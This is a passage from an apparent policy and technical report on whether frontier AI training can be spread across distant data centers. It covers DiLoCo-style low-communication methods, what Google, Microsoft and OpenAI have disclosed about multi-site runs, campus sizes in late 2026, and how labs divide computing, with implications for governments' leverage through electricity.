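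Adding learners reduced quality much more than making exchanges rarer. When Horoi and colleagues kept eight learners and raised H from 30 to 240, DiLoCo's penalty on the smaller model rose from 2.4 to 4.4 percent. Going from eight learners to 64 raised it to 10.9 percent. That is a problem for a lab that wants to use hundreds of very small sites. But part of the penalty may come from tiny batches. With 128 learners, each had only 4,096 tokens per step, or two passages of text. If 250 sites shared the batch in Epoch AI's run, each would have more than 4 million tokens per step.

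Offsetting even these small penalties takes a lot of computing. In the same tests, increasing the synchronous model from 178 million to 512 million parameters took about eight times as much computing and lowered its loss by 8.6 percent. At that rate, a lab would need 45 percent more computing to offset DiLoCo's 1.6 percent penalty. DiLoCo's own loss fell faster between 512 million and 1 billion parameters, and at that rate the lab would need 27 percent more.

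The effect of H is not always so regular. In *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025), Nedelkoski, Acker and colleagues trained a very small, three-layer language model and measured its perplexity, another gauge of prediction error. With two learners, perplexity rose from 34.1 for synchronous training to 35.4 at H = 128 and 36.4 at H = 512. With four learners, it fell from 34.1 to 33.3 at H = 128, then rose to 36.0 at H = 512. A wealthy lab has little reason to raise H that high, since three channels per link are enough at H = 24.

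Larger models seem to lose less quality. In the table, the penalty for eight learners falls from 2.4 to 1.6 percent as the model grows. The main study of this trend is Charles and colleagues' 2025 work on scaling laws for DiLoCo. According to a summary by Horoi and colleagues, DiLoCo improves predictably with model size and can match or beat synchronous training with the same amount of computing, but more learners still make the result worse.

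### Learners that do not wait for each other

In Streaming DiLoCo, the learners still have to keep pace with one another, so a failure at one can stop them all. Google's Decoupled DiLoCo, from April 2026, removes this dependence by letting each learner train at its own speed. Each learner regularly reports how many steps it has taken and tokens it has processed to a central synchronizer, a program that runs on ordinary processors and keeps the shared version of the model.

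When a fragment is due, the synchronizer collects it from the learners that have reported, combines their versions, applies the outer optimizer and sends the result back. It needs reports from only a minimum number of learners (the quorum), which Google set to one in most tests. If a learner is offline, the synchronizer gives it a weight of zero and continues.

With a quorum of one, the synchronizer might update the model after a report from a single learner. To include more of them, it waits a little longer, but never so long that a learner has to stop. The time it can spare is

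slack = τ × step time − (time to reach the quorum + time to synchronize)

where τ is the number of steps an exchange may take. With τ = 2, five-second steps, three seconds to reach the quorum and two to synchronize, the slack is five seconds. The synchronizer may use a fixed share of this as a grace window.

Douillard, Rush and colleagues tested the grace window on eight learners that used two generations of Google's chips and ran at different speeds. When the synchronizer waited for all eight, goodput, the share of the cluster's time that goes into useful training, was 84 percent. When it waited for only one, with no grace window, goodput rose to 100 percent, but the average score on vision tests dropped from 37.6 to 25.7. Adding the grace window raised the score to 37.0 and kept goodput at 100 percent.

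The synchronizer also has to decide how much each learner's version counts. It uses this formula:

weight = tokens × (tokens ÷ steps)

A learner that processes 48 million tokens in 24 steps gets a weight of 48 × 2 = 96, which is its tokens multiplied by its tokens per step, both in millions. A slower learner that completes only 12 steps of the same size gets 24 × 2 = 48. A learner with half the chips might take 24 steps of 1 million tokens each, for a weight of 24 × 1 = 24. That is half the slower learner's weight for the same number of tokens, because the formula gives more weight to tokens processed in fewer, larger steps.

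### The evidence on quality

Google compared Decoupled DiLoCo, using eight learners, with synchronous data parallelism at three model sizes. The table gives the average scores on seven text tests and seven vision tests.

| Parameters | Text, synchronous | Text, Decoupled DiLoCo | Vision, synchronous | Vision, Decoupled DiLoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 55.1 | 54.4 | 38.2 | 37.6 |
| 5 billion | 62.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 | 47.2 |
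| 9 billion | 67.8 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 55.3 |

Douillard, Rush and colleagues conclude that Decoupled DiLoCo and synchronous training perform equally well. The text scores support this, but Decoupled DiLoCo's vision scores are slightly lower at every size. Longer training may close the gap. When Google trained the 2-billion-parameter model on 1.3 trillion tokens, 50 times as many as in the table's runs, Decoupled DiLoCo scored higher on both text (64.9 against 64.5) and vision (52.1 against 50.6). It also came within half a point of synchronous training on a mixture-of-experts model, the type that Epoch AI's design uses.

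The test scores are too coarse to rule out a meaningful penalty. In another experiment in the same paper, Google gave a synchronous run about 50 percent more computing. The run's loss fell by 0.8 percent, but its average text score rose only from 60.1 to 60.8. A method could therefore waste a good deal of a lab's computing and still appear to match synchronous training on text. The average vision score was more sensitive, rising by 1.9 points, so the small deficits in the table are harder to dismiss as noise.

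### Simulated failures and real distance

Google's results on hardware failures come from a simulation. Google ran the experiments on about a thousand real chips, while a program simulated chip failures in a much larger cluster, and Google shrank the real batches to match. Each simulated chip failed once a year on average, which means a failure every 26 seconds in a cluster of 1.2 million chips.

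The table shows the resulting goodput. An elastic system can pause for tens of seconds after a failure and then continue on the remaining chips.

| Simulated chips | Synchronous, not elastic | Synchronous, elastic | 8 learners | 16 learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 72% | 88% | 98% | 99% |
| 1.2 million | 27% | 58% | 88% | 93% |
| 2.4 million | 18% | 40% | 80% | 86% |

When a chip fails in Decoupled DiLoCo, only its own learner has to pause. Google's announcement (Douillard 2026, *Decoupled DiLoCo*) compares the method's 88 percent with 27 percent, but the elastic system's 58 percent is the fairer comparison, since Google already has such a system. The failure rate is also arbitrary, and the paper itself calls it aggressive. If each chip failed only once in eight years, a cluster of 1.2 million chips would have as many failures as the table's cluster of 150,000, and the gap would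 shrink to 98 percent against 88 percent.

The failures did little damage to the models. A 5-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion tokens, with simulated failures at the scale of 1.2 million chips, averaged 69.8 on text and 58.6 on vision. Elastic synchronous training scored 69.7 and 59.4 under the same conditions.

Even a lab with one giant campus might adopt Decoupled DiLoCo to lose less time to failures. Once its training run consists of independent learners, moving some of them to another site takes little extra work.

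In a separate test over real distances, Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model with eight learners in four regions of the United States: one in the Midwest, two in the South, two on the Great Plains and three in the West. According to Douillard, the links between them carried 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing connections between data centers can supply. Each step took about as long as it did with all eight learners in one data center.

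Synchronous training over the same links was more than 10 to 20 times slower. Douillard, Rush and colleagues call this comparison "somewhat contrived", because a lab planning a large run would arrange faster links in advance. They give no quality scores for the 12-billion-parameter model, but distance alone should make little difference to quality as long as the exchanges finish on time. In this run, the exchanges fitted within a single step.

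### When a site drops out

The simulated failures hit individual chips, and a site losing power is a bigger disruption. In the closest test to that, Google trained a 2-billion-parameter model with four permanent learners and up to 12 more that joined and left during the run, imitating a cycle of day and night. With the same total amount of computing, the extra learners cut the training time to 62 percent of what the four would have needed alone, and the test scores hardly changed. Synchronous training with the same extra chips took 80 percent of the time it needed without them.

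A learner can rejoin with slightly outdated parameters after a short interruption. After a long one, it first has to copy the model and the inner optimizer's records from another learner, which comes to three numbers for every parameter. In Google's design this has to happen within H steps. For a model of 72 trillion parameters at 16 bits per number, the copy is about 3.5 petabits, and 24 steps of five seconds last two minutes:

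3.5 petabits ÷ 120 seconds ≈ 29 terabits per second

That is 12 times the speed that normal operation requires. With slower links, the other learners would have to stop until the copy was finished. The lab would also have to protect the synchronizer. Google splits it into parts, one for each learner, and relies on every part to keep running when its learner fails. A part at the site that loses power would need backup power.

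*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* lets a training round continue when some learners fail to connect. In one version, the learners pair up at random after each round and average their latest changes, while a slower exchange among all of them runs in the background. If a pair fails to connect, their copies of the model differ more for a while. Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues report that, on models of up to about a billion parameters, training progress was comparable to DiLoCo's or closely matched it.

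### How good the link has to be

Telecom engineers design long-distance links to deliver data without errors 99.999 percent of the time. *A Link Budget for Learning* (Reddy, 2026), a simulation study from November, examines how much of that reliability DiLoCo needs. Four simulated sites send their model updates to a hub over fiber.

Most of the results come from a toy model with 22,000 parameters. Sending 5 bits per number raised its final loss by 0.4 percent, and sending 4 bits raised it by 1.8 percent. In longer runs the rounding errors built up, and the increase in loss with 4 bits reached 86 percent. That increase disappeared when the hub updated its own copy with the same rounded numbers it sent to the sites, which kept all copies identical.

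When each site in the toy model missed 2 percent of the exchanges, the loss rose by 0.8 percent, which is within the margin of error. When sites missed between a fifth and a quarter of them, the loss rose by 6.7 percent if the outages were short and 15.9 percent if they were long. But a less reliable link saves little money. Over 1,000 kilometers, accepting more downtime increased the number of values a channel could carry by only 6 percent, while sending 5 bits instead of 16 tripled it. At Reddy's rate for 5-bit numbers, 158 billion values per second, the fragments of a 72-trillion-parameter model would fill about four channels.

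Some bits have to arrive intact. Reddy's format sends numbers in blocks of 32, with one scale factor per block. In a run with a 70-million-parameter language model, an error rate of one in a million on the scale factors ruined the training.

That language model tolerated even 1 bit per number, but Reddy tested it only early in training. However, when Google tested a 2-billion-parameter model over a full run of 26 billion tokens, sending 4 bits raised the loss by 0.09 percent, 2 bits by 32 percent and 1 bit by 83 percent. The 4-bit model kept its text score but lost about two points on vision. On present evidence, 4 bits is therefore about the lowest a lab could safely go. If a very large model needed all 16 bits, the links would have to carry 9.6 terabits per second, which is still only 12 channels.

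### From 9 billion parameters to 72 trillion

Epoch AI's model would be 8,000 times as large as the biggest one in Google's quality comparison and would train on about 1,500 times as much data as Google's longest run. If each of the 23 sites were a learner, the run would have nearly three times as many learners as Google's main tests. When Google trained the 2-billion-parameter model with 16 learners instead of eight, the average vision score fell from 37.6 to 33.6. Douillard, Rush and colleagues expect larger models and longer training to reduce this loss.

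By late 2026, low-communication training had reached somewhat larger models. Douillard, Rush and colleagues list Covenant-72B among the variants of DiLoCo. Independent participants trained this 72-billion-parameter model over the public internet. It has a thousandth of the parameters of Epoch AI's 72-trillion-parameter model. The trend with size is encouraging, but it comes from models so small that it is weak evidence about one as large as Epoch AI's.

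A lab that can build the fast network has good reason to prefer it. For the ten-gigawatt run, the network adds about 1.7 percent to the cost of the data centers and servers, and waiting for exchanges adds about 5 percent to the length of the run. Leaving aside the time it saves when hardware fails, low-communication training is better only if its quality penalty is equivalent to losing less than 6 or 7 percent of the computing. Judging by the small models that Horoi and colleagues and Google trained, that threshold corresponds to a loss between 0.1 and 0.4 percent higher. A difference that small would not show up in Google's test scores.

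But if a lab can't get the fast network, even a penalty equivalent to 20 or 30 percent of the computing could be better than waiting. Long-distance transceivers may take more than a year to arrive, the sites may be on different continents, or an authority may have refused a large site after the lab had planned around it.

The lab could also combine the two methods by linking nearby sites with fast fiber, training synchronously within each group, and using DiLoCo between groups, with each group treated as one learner. Four groups of about six sites would make four learners. In Horoi and colleagues' tests, the penalty with four learners was 0.8 percent for the 512-million-parameter model, half the penalty with eight. The lab would still have to build petabit links within each group, but it could rent the long links between groups.

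## What developers have built and disclosed

Google has trained leading models across several data centers since 2023, synchronizing them at every training step, but it has published very little about where those data centers are. The leverage a government gets from electricity depends more on their location than on their number, because it can block two buildings that share a utility and a city council as easily as one. Most other developers have disclosed even less about how they divide their training runs, while the campuses they build keep getting larger.

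### Google's multi-site runs

*Gemini* (2023), Google's technical report on its first Gemini models, says that the largest, Gemini Ultra, was trained across several data centers. Google used TPUs, its own AI chips, in groups of 4,096 called SuperPods. It divided the model among the chips inside each SuperPod and used data parallelism between SuperPods. Epoch AI's ten-gigawatt design divides the work the same way. Google had trained its previous flagship model, PaLM 2, in a single facility, according to the trade publication DCD.

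Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, told DCD that Google trained Gemini Ultra across "multiple sites, and multiple clusters within those sites", but did not say how many. He said that spreading the run let it survive a power failure or other trouble in one place, and let Google use more machines than one place had the space and power for. Power was therefore already a consideration two years before the largest runs reached the 100 to 150 megawatts that EPRI estimated for 2025. The first reason also gives a hint about location, because using several sites protects a run from a power failure only if their power supplies are at least partly separate.

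In a February 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, recalled that Google trained Gemini 1.5 in more than one metropolitan area and that its largest runs spanned "multiple metro areas" while staying fully synchronous. Like Epoch AI, he thought bandwidth mattered more than delay, and he was not worried about 50 milliseconds between sites. In that time a signal can make a round trip between places 5,000 kilometers apart. But Dean gave the 50 milliseconds as an example of a tolerable delay, and he did not say how far apart Google's sites were.

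Google's early systems ran on slow, ordinary processors and did not synchronize, so each copy of the model sent in its updates whenever they were ready. Noam Shazeer, another senior Google researcher, said in the same interview that he was much happier with synchronous training because he could repeat an experiment and get the same result. Dean expected that larger runs might push Google back toward less synchronization. Some low-communication methods make results hard to reproduce, a drawback that test scores do not measure.

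*Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes another, larger synchronous run, on several pods of 8,960 chips each in multiple data centers. Hardware failures interrupted it several times an hour. In earlier runs, each failure stopped training for ten minutes or more while the software found healthy machines. Google's elastic system for Gemini 2.5 cut that delay to tens of seconds, and training then ran at about 97 percent of normal speed until the failed slice of chips recovered.

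The chips were computing for 93.4 percent of the run. Reconfiguring after failures took about half of the remaining time, and rare failures that the elastic system could not handle took the other half. Reconfiguring therefore took about two minutes of every hour, enough for four interruptions of 30 seconds each. If four interruptions an hour had each lasted ten minutes, the run would have lost 40 minutes of every hour.

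*Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, June 2026) reports a goodput of 93 percent for the Gemini 2.5 run, against 97 percent for Gemini 1.0 at a smaller scale. The real drop was probably larger, because the Gemini 1.0 figure counts only time spent on useful new steps, while the Gemini 2.5 figure includes steps that were repeated or rolled back during debugging. These made up about 4.5 percent of the run's steps, and without them goodput was about 89 percent.

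Goodput measures how reliable a run is and does not capture how much the distance between sites slows training. If slow links added a second to every step, that second would still count as useful time. NVIDIA's two-site test measured this slowdown directly, but neither Gemini report measures it.

When sites share gradients, a chip that makes silent arithmetic errors at one site puts wrong numbers into the average that every copy of the model receives. During the Gemini 2.5 run, Google's software immediately repeated any step with suspicious results, about 0.25 percent of all steps, and found a real hardware fault in 6 percent of the repeats. It usually identified the faulty chip within minutes, which had taken many hours in earlier runs.

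Elasticity affects how much leverage governments get from electricity, because a government might cut a site's power during a run. With data parallelism, the other sites still have a full copy of the model, so they could continue training. But the failures Google describes are small. If losing one slice reduces speed by 3 percent, a slice is about 3 percent of the machine. Losing one of four equal sites would reduce speed by 25 percent, and Google has not reported a frontier run that survived such a loss.

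### How far apart Google's data centers were

Epoch AI suspects that Gemini 2.5 was trained in two to four data center buildings close to each other, possibly all on Google's campus in New Albany, Ohio. It guessed from the model's release date that the training run took between 5 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁶ operations. A 100-day run of that size would need 2 to 20 pods, drawing 20 to 200 megawatts, with a central estimate of 40 megawatts.

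The run may have needed twice as much power as estimated. Epoch AI assumed a top speed of 918 trillion operations per second for each chip, but Jouppi and colleagues list the same chip at 459 trillion, for both 16-bit and 8-bit numbers. At that speed, the run would need twice as many pods and about 40 to 400 megawatts. A 400-megawatt run might well have needed a second power connection in 2025, though a 40-megawatt run would not. The correction therefore makes it a little less likely that all the pods were in one place.

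Dean's account also counts against Epoch AI's guess. He knows Google's systems from the inside, and he spoke only months before the Gemini 2.5 report came out. But he did not mention Gemini 2.5 by name, so the two accounts can both be right. The confusion arises partly because "data center" can mean a single building. Epoch AI generally treats buildings less than about 10 kilometers apart as one data center, so by that standard a run in "multiple datacenters" may have used only one site.

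If Epoch AI is right about Gemini 2.5, dividing the training run among buildings barely reduced the host government's leverage, because one utility and one set of local officials could have stopped work in every building. If the sites had been in different metropolitan areas, no single city could have stopped the run, but a US state containing all the sites could have. Google has published approximate locations for its Decoupled DiLoCo experiment in four US regions, but that model had only 12 billion parameters.

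Google has disclosed less detail since Gemini 2.5. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) names the type of chip and the software, and says generally that training can be spread over many chips, but it doesn't give the number of pods or data centers. The card for a later model, *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, refers readers to an earlier card for such details. Google does not appear to have published more detail about Gemini 4.

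Google is more open about what its network can do. In April 2026, Siman-Tov and Singh wrote in *Introducing Virgo Network, Google’s scale-out AI data center fabric* that training now needs more power and space than a single data center has. The new Virgo network joins up to 134,000 of Google's latest training chips in one data center, and an older network called Jupiter links different sites for very large runs. Google Cloud says it can connect more than a million chips across several sites, which would take at least eight data centers of 134,000 chips each. Some of those data centers may well be next to each other, since Siman-Tov and Singh describe the design philosophy as "campus-as-a-computer". Google's *Our eighth generation TPUs* gives a goodput target of over 97 percent for these chips. All these claims are about a product's capacity, and Google has not tied them to a particular model.

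### Microsoft's Fairwater sites

Microsoft has been much clearer about where its sites are. Its Fairwater data center in Atlanta began operating in October 2025. A dedicated network connects it to another Fairwater site in Wisconsin, roughly 700 miles (1,100 kilometers) away according to the news site GeekWire, which is close to the distance in NVIDIA's test. The two sites are in different US states and have different utilities, so no state or local authority controls both.

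Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, which announced the Atlanta site, attributes the distance between the sites to the availability of land and power, which made it "at this point necessary" to spread the work out. GeekWire adds that Microsoft wanted to avoid depending on the energy available in one part of the country. Multi-site training threatens the leverage governments get from electricity because it lets developers avoid this dependence.

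According to Microsoft's *Infinite scale*, the company added over 120,000 "fiber miles" across the United States in a year, but the network is smaller than that figure suggests. Telecom companies usually count every strand in a cable separately. If Microsoft does too, that is enough fiber for about 420 miles of 288-strand cable, and Epoch AI's ring of 23 sites would need about six times as much. Microsoft also reused some cables it had acquired years earlier.

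Even so, the link could support synchronous training of fairly large models. If all of the 400 terabits per second that Microsoft has quoted for its network were available between the two sites, they could exchange 100 terabits in a quarter of a second. That is the gradient, at 16 bits per parameter, of a model with about 6 trillion parameters, three times the size of Llama 4 Behemoth. Microsoft also says the network can support models with "hundreds of trillions of parameters". For 200 trillion parameters, the exchange would take eight seconds, so Microsoft would need faster links or a method that sends less data.

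Microsoft describes two uses for the network. The first is to train a single model across all the sites, and Alistair Speirs, a general manager at the company, described the whole network as supporting one job. The second is to send different kinds of work to different sites, such as initial training on text to one and reinforcement learning to another. This does not require synchronizing the sites at every step, but it is no help with a single run that is too big for any one site.

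Neither of Microsoft's announcements names a model trained across Wisconsin and Atlanta. Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, said that labs need to be able to train across regions but that "nobody's really run into that problem yet". His remark overlooks Google's runs, unless he meant only larger runs or longer distances. It also suggests that in late 2025 Microsoft had little experience with such training.

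Microsoft chose the Atlanta site for its reliable grid supply and left out the usual on-site generators and backup power for the AI chips, which saved money and construction time. If the utility cuts the supply, most of the computing there has to stop. A second site in another state helps protect against that if Microsoft's software can continue a training run on half of the chips.

### OpenAI and the other labs

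OpenAI seems to have gone back from training models at several sites to training them at one. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a paper on the governance problems that multi-site training creates, lists GPT-4.5 among the models that developers have trained in more than one data center, though the distances between the data centers are not public. OpenAI reported in *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) that it had trained GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, at its site in Abilene, Texas. Perhaps OpenAI split the earlier run because no single site had enough chips, and stopped once Abilene had enough. Other sites may still have contributed to GPT-5.5 in smaller ways, such as by generating some of the training data.

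In May 2026, OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* described MRC, a network protocol that OpenAI uses in Abilene and in Microsoft's Fairwater supercomputers. MRC connects more than 100,000 chips within one cluster and has carried synchronous training for several OpenAI models. The article does not mention any training run that spanned two sites.

The evidence that OpenAI and Microsoft already train across distant sites is mostly their spending. Dylan Patel, who co-wrote *Multi-Datacenter Training*, told Transformer that Microsoft alone had signed fiber deals worth over $10 billion to connect its data centers, and he took this as a sign that the two companies had worked out how to train across distant sites. His firm, SemiAnalysis, had written in 2024 that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were already carrying out plans to train across several campuses. But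 Microsoft would also need fast links to move data and jobs between sites, so the fiber deals don't prove that it trains across them.

More public information is available about the buildings used by Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI, than about their training runs. Anthropic uses an Amazon-owned campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, and Epoch AI also lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, SpaceXAI's older cluster in Memphis. Anthropic therefore already has large amounts of computing in two US states. Amazon's sites run on its own Trainium chips and SpaceXAI's mainly on NVIDIA's, so a synchronous run across both would be awkward to set up. Cignal AI reported that Meta has installed long-distance optical modules between its AI sites, which suggests the sites are linked but doesn't show that Meta has trained a model across them. In China, the GeoPipe test joined three data centers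 but used only 64 chips, so it is weak evidence of how leading Chinese labs train their models.

### The largest campuses in late 2026

Developers also built much larger single campuses while they were building these networks. The table combines Epoch AI's estimates from the end of November with the planned sizes in its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). A dash means the campus was not among the top five on that measure.

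| Campus | Company | Power now (MW) | Planned power (MW) | Planned completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,531 | 2027 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon, for Anthropic | 1,037 | 1,925 | 2028 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle, for OpenAI | 824 | – | – |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 | – | – |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | – | – |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | Microsoft | – | 2,263 | 2028 |
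| Stargate New Mexico | OpenAI | – | 1,750 | 2028 |
| Hyperion | Meta | – | 1,632 | 2028 |

These figures cover only the computing equipment. Cooling and other systems add 20 to 50 percent, so Colossus 2 may need 1.5 to 1.9 gigawatts in total. Epoch AI works mainly from satellite images, permits and company statements, and estimates that about 80 percent of its figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The figures also change quickly. In early November, Epoch AI put Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts, behind New Carlisle.

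Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Colossus 2 now has the equivalent of 1.475 million H100 chips, each with a top speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second. If the whole campus worked on one run for 100 days at 30 percent of that speed, it would perform

1.475 million × 10¹⁵ × 0.3 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁷ operations

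This is more than seven times the total for Grok 4. Smaller campuses also have ample capacity for large training runs. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Fairwater Atlanta could complete 23 GPT-4-sized runs a month.

The lack of a confirmed frontier run across distant campuses is only weak evidence that such runs are impractical, because labs with a campus this large have had little need to try. Google's statement about training outgrowing a single data center may also be true of Google's buildings but not of the largest campuses in the industry.

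Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin is the biggest campus in the table by planned size, and it belongs to the best-documented long-distance training network. Microsoft is using multi-site training to combine giant sites, which reduces its dependence on any one US state, but each host would still control a large part of the total. If a developer divided the same load among dozens of ordinary grid connections, each host would control a much smaller share.

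### Why developers prefer one large campus

Epoch AI expects developers to keep a training run on one campus whenever they can, mainly because that is simpler. A run across several sites needs more complicated software to schedule work, synchronize the chips and save copies of the model to restart from. It also depends on long-distance links between the sites.

In OpenAI's own clusters, connections between switches sometimes dropped out several times a minute during training. OpenAI found no measurable effect on training, because its network spreads each transfer over hundreds of paths and avoids a broken one within microseconds. OpenAI could also restart four major switches during a run without warning the training team. But two distant sites have far fewer independent routes between them, and an excavator that cuts a cable can break hundreds of fibers at once.

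A single campus also lets the developer use training methods that need too much communication to work across several sites, along with any method that does work across them. Each chip at Fairwater has an 800-gigabit connection to the others at its site, so 100,000 chips could send 80 petabits per second between them, 200 times the capacity Microsoft has quoted for its long-distance network. Microsoft gave the Fairwater buildings two stories to shorten the cables between racks. Epoch AI thinks current trends in training favor dividing the work, but notes that a new technique could reverse them after a developer has committed billions of dollars to scattered sites.

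Local approvals and labor also give developers a reason to build fewer, larger sites. OpenAI's list of what a site needs includes power, land, permits, transmission, workers and community support. A developer with ten sites has to arrange all of this ten times, under different rules, and find skilled workers and materials in each place. This helps explain why, according to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI's staff were looking for sites of 800 megawatts to 1.2 gigawatts in 2025.

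When the grid cannot supply a large campus, some developers plan to generate the power themselves and keep the campus on one site. In October 2025, Epoch AI knew of no planned AI data center with more than a gigawatt of off-grid power. By September 2026, Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data centers* (2026) had reported that the largest new proposals still featured power generation entirely off the grid. It also found that proposals for campuses over 100 megawatts continued their record growth in the first half of 2026. These are only proposals, but they suggest that many developers would rather deal with gas suppliers and air permits than divide a campus.

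This preference may not last if training runs grow much larger. Epoch AI predicted in 2025 that developers would build single sites of up to about a gigawatt, and would link several sites of a few hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts each once they needed more than 10 gigawatts. Colossus 2 and New Carlisle have already passed one gigawatt. But EPRI forecasts that the largest run in 2030 will need at least 4 gigawatts, well above the 2.3 gigawatts of computing equipment planned for Fairwater Wisconsin. If that forecast is right and campuses do not grow far beyond their current plans, even the developers with the largest sites will have to link two or more of them.

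## How much of a lab's computing must be joined in one run

A frontier lab uses only part of its computing for any one training run. It uses the rest to run experiments, produce training data and answer users, and most of that work can easily be split among distant sites. The larger the share of computing that has to stay together, the more a lab loses when a government refuses it a very large site.

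### What each kind of work exchanges

Labs use their chips for five main kinds of work:

- Pretraining: the model learns to predict text from a huge collection. Sites that share the run exchange gradients at every step, or changes to the parameters every few dozen steps.
- Reinforcement learning: the model attempts tasks such as programming problems, a program scores the attempts (called rollouts), and training makes the successful behavior more likely. Sites that generate rollouts need a fresh copy of the model from time to time.
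- Synthetic data: a finished model writes text for another model to train on. A site needs one copy of the finished model and sends back text.
- Experiments: researchers train many models, most of them small, to test ideas. Each experiment can stay at one site.
- Serving users, or inference: a site needs one copy of each released model and can answer requests without the other sites.

The table shows roughly what this means for a model the size of Llama 4 Behemoth, which has 2 trillion parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, a full copy takes up 32 terabits.

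| Work | What crosses between sites | Link speed |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous pretraining | The full gradient, in a quarter of a second | 128 terabits per second |
| Low-communication pretraining | One of 24 fragments, at 4 bits per number, every five seconds | 67 gigabits per second |
| Reinforcement learning rollouts | A new copy every ten minutes, and text in return | 54 gigabits per second |
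| Synthetic data | One copy at the start, then text | Under 1 gigabit per second |
| Serving users | One copy per release, then requests and answers | Under 1 gigabit per second |
| Experiments | Training data at the start, results at the end | 10 gigabits per second delivers 30 trillion tokens in about a day |

Text takes up very little network capacity. Behemoth has 288 billion active parameters, and generating a token takes about two operations for each. A 20-megawatt site with the chips in Epoch AI's ten-gigawatt design, running at 10 percent of their top speed, would produce about 7 million tokens per second. At 64 bits per token, that is less than half a gigabit per second.

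Experiments vary the most of the five. A lab may train a large model that it never releases, and that run needs as big a site as a run for a released model would. But two such runs don't need to exchange anything with each other.

Epoch AI expects that in practice much of a 10-gigawatt cluster's computing would go into synthetic data and rollouts. It based its design on pretraining alone because pretraining is the hardest work to split across distant sites.

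### Reinforcement learning with distant rollout sites

Early systems for reinforcement learning used the same chips for two jobs in turn, first generating rollouts and then training on them. An asynchronous system gives the jobs to different chips, which work at the same time:

1. A rollout site fetches a copy of the model and attempts a set of tasks.
2. A program scores each attempt, for example by running the code the model wrote.
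3. The site sends back the text and the scores, along with the probability that the model gave to each token.
4. The learner, a group of closely linked chips, trains on a batch of scored rollouts and makes the new version of the model available.

In a simplified version of GRPO, a common training method, the model tries each problem several times and the learner compares each attempt's score with the average. If two of four attempts succeed and score 1, and the other two fail and score 0, the average is 0.5. The learner then makes the successful attempts more likely, with a weight of +0.5, and the failed ones less likely, with a weight of −0.5.

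The rollouts come from a slightly older version of the model, so the learner adjusts for the difference. It multiplies each token's weight by

ratio = probability in the current model ÷ probability when the site wrote the token

A token that had a probability of 0.20 and now has 0.25 gets a ratio of 1.25. The more the two versions differ, the less reliable this correction becomes. Training on rollouts that are too old gives worse results, even if the chips are always busy.

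In *Laminar* (2025), Sheng, Tong and colleagues built and measured an asynchronous system at the University of Hong Kong and ByteDance. They found that in systems that alternate between generating rollouts and training, generation takes up to 83.1 percent of the total time. Much of that time is spent waiting, because the longest 1 percent of rollouts can be ten times as long as a typical one. Earlier asynchronous systems reduced the waiting but still sent new weights to all the rollout chips at the same time.

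In Laminar, the learner sends each new version of the weights to relays, which keep it in the servers' ordinary memory. Each group of rollout chips fetches the latest version when it is ready, without interrupting the learner. When only a few long attempts remain on some machines, Laminar moves them onto a few other machines, and the freed machines start new attempts with the latest weights. The job continues if a rollout machine fails.

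Laminar processed training data up to 5.48 times as fast as the systems that Sheng and colleagues compared it with, on clusters of up to 1,024 chips. All the chips in each test were in one cluster, so the result does not directly test distant sites. The calculation for long links is encouraging, however. A single 800-gigabit channel could deliver a 2-trillion-parameter model in 40 seconds, and the distance would add only milliseconds. Epoch AI's 72-trillion-parameter model would take 24 minutes, or about two and a half minutes with ten channels. By comparison, the ring for synchronous pretraining needs 7,680 channels on every link.

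The learner can use a small share of a job's chips. Sheng and colleagues mention that xAI scaled one reinforcement learning job to 200,000 chips, which would draw about 300 megawatts at 1.5 kilowatts each. If generation took 83 percent of the chips, only about 50 megawatts would have to be at the learner's site. The learner's real share would probably be higher, since a system like Laminar removes some of the waiting and needs fewer rollout chips. Even if the learner took a third of the chips, 200 megawatts of the load could be at other sites.

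### How labs divide their computing

OpenAI divided its computing about evenly between research and inference (serving users) in 2025, after giving research the larger share in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). For Anthropic in 2025, Epoch AI puts research at $4.1 billion and inference at $2.7 billion, a split of 60 to 40. It estimated the inference figure from Anthropic's revenue and reported profit margin. Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing shows that the company spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, with less than a third going to serve customers (Downing, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026).

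Most research computing does not go into the runs that produce released models. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that these final runs, including both pretraining and reinforcement learning, accounted for 9.6 percent of the total at OpenAI in 2024. The share was 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese developers. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. The estimates have wide margins of error. MiniMax's share, for instance, might be as low as 12 percent if its video models are excluded.

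These are shares of spending. Denain and Wu caution that research jobs keep chips less busy than final runs do, so research makes up a smaller share of operations than of spending. Spending is the better guide to electricity needs, since a lab has to find power for its chips whether or not it uses them efficiently.

If OpenAI's final runs still took about a tenth of its research computing in 2025, they took about a twentieth of all its computing. Its chips drew 0.6 gigawatts at the start of that year and 1.9 at the end, or about 1.1 on average. Even if OpenAI had packed all its final training for the year into a single run of 100 days, that run would have drawn about

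1.1 GW × 0.05 × (365 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.2 GW

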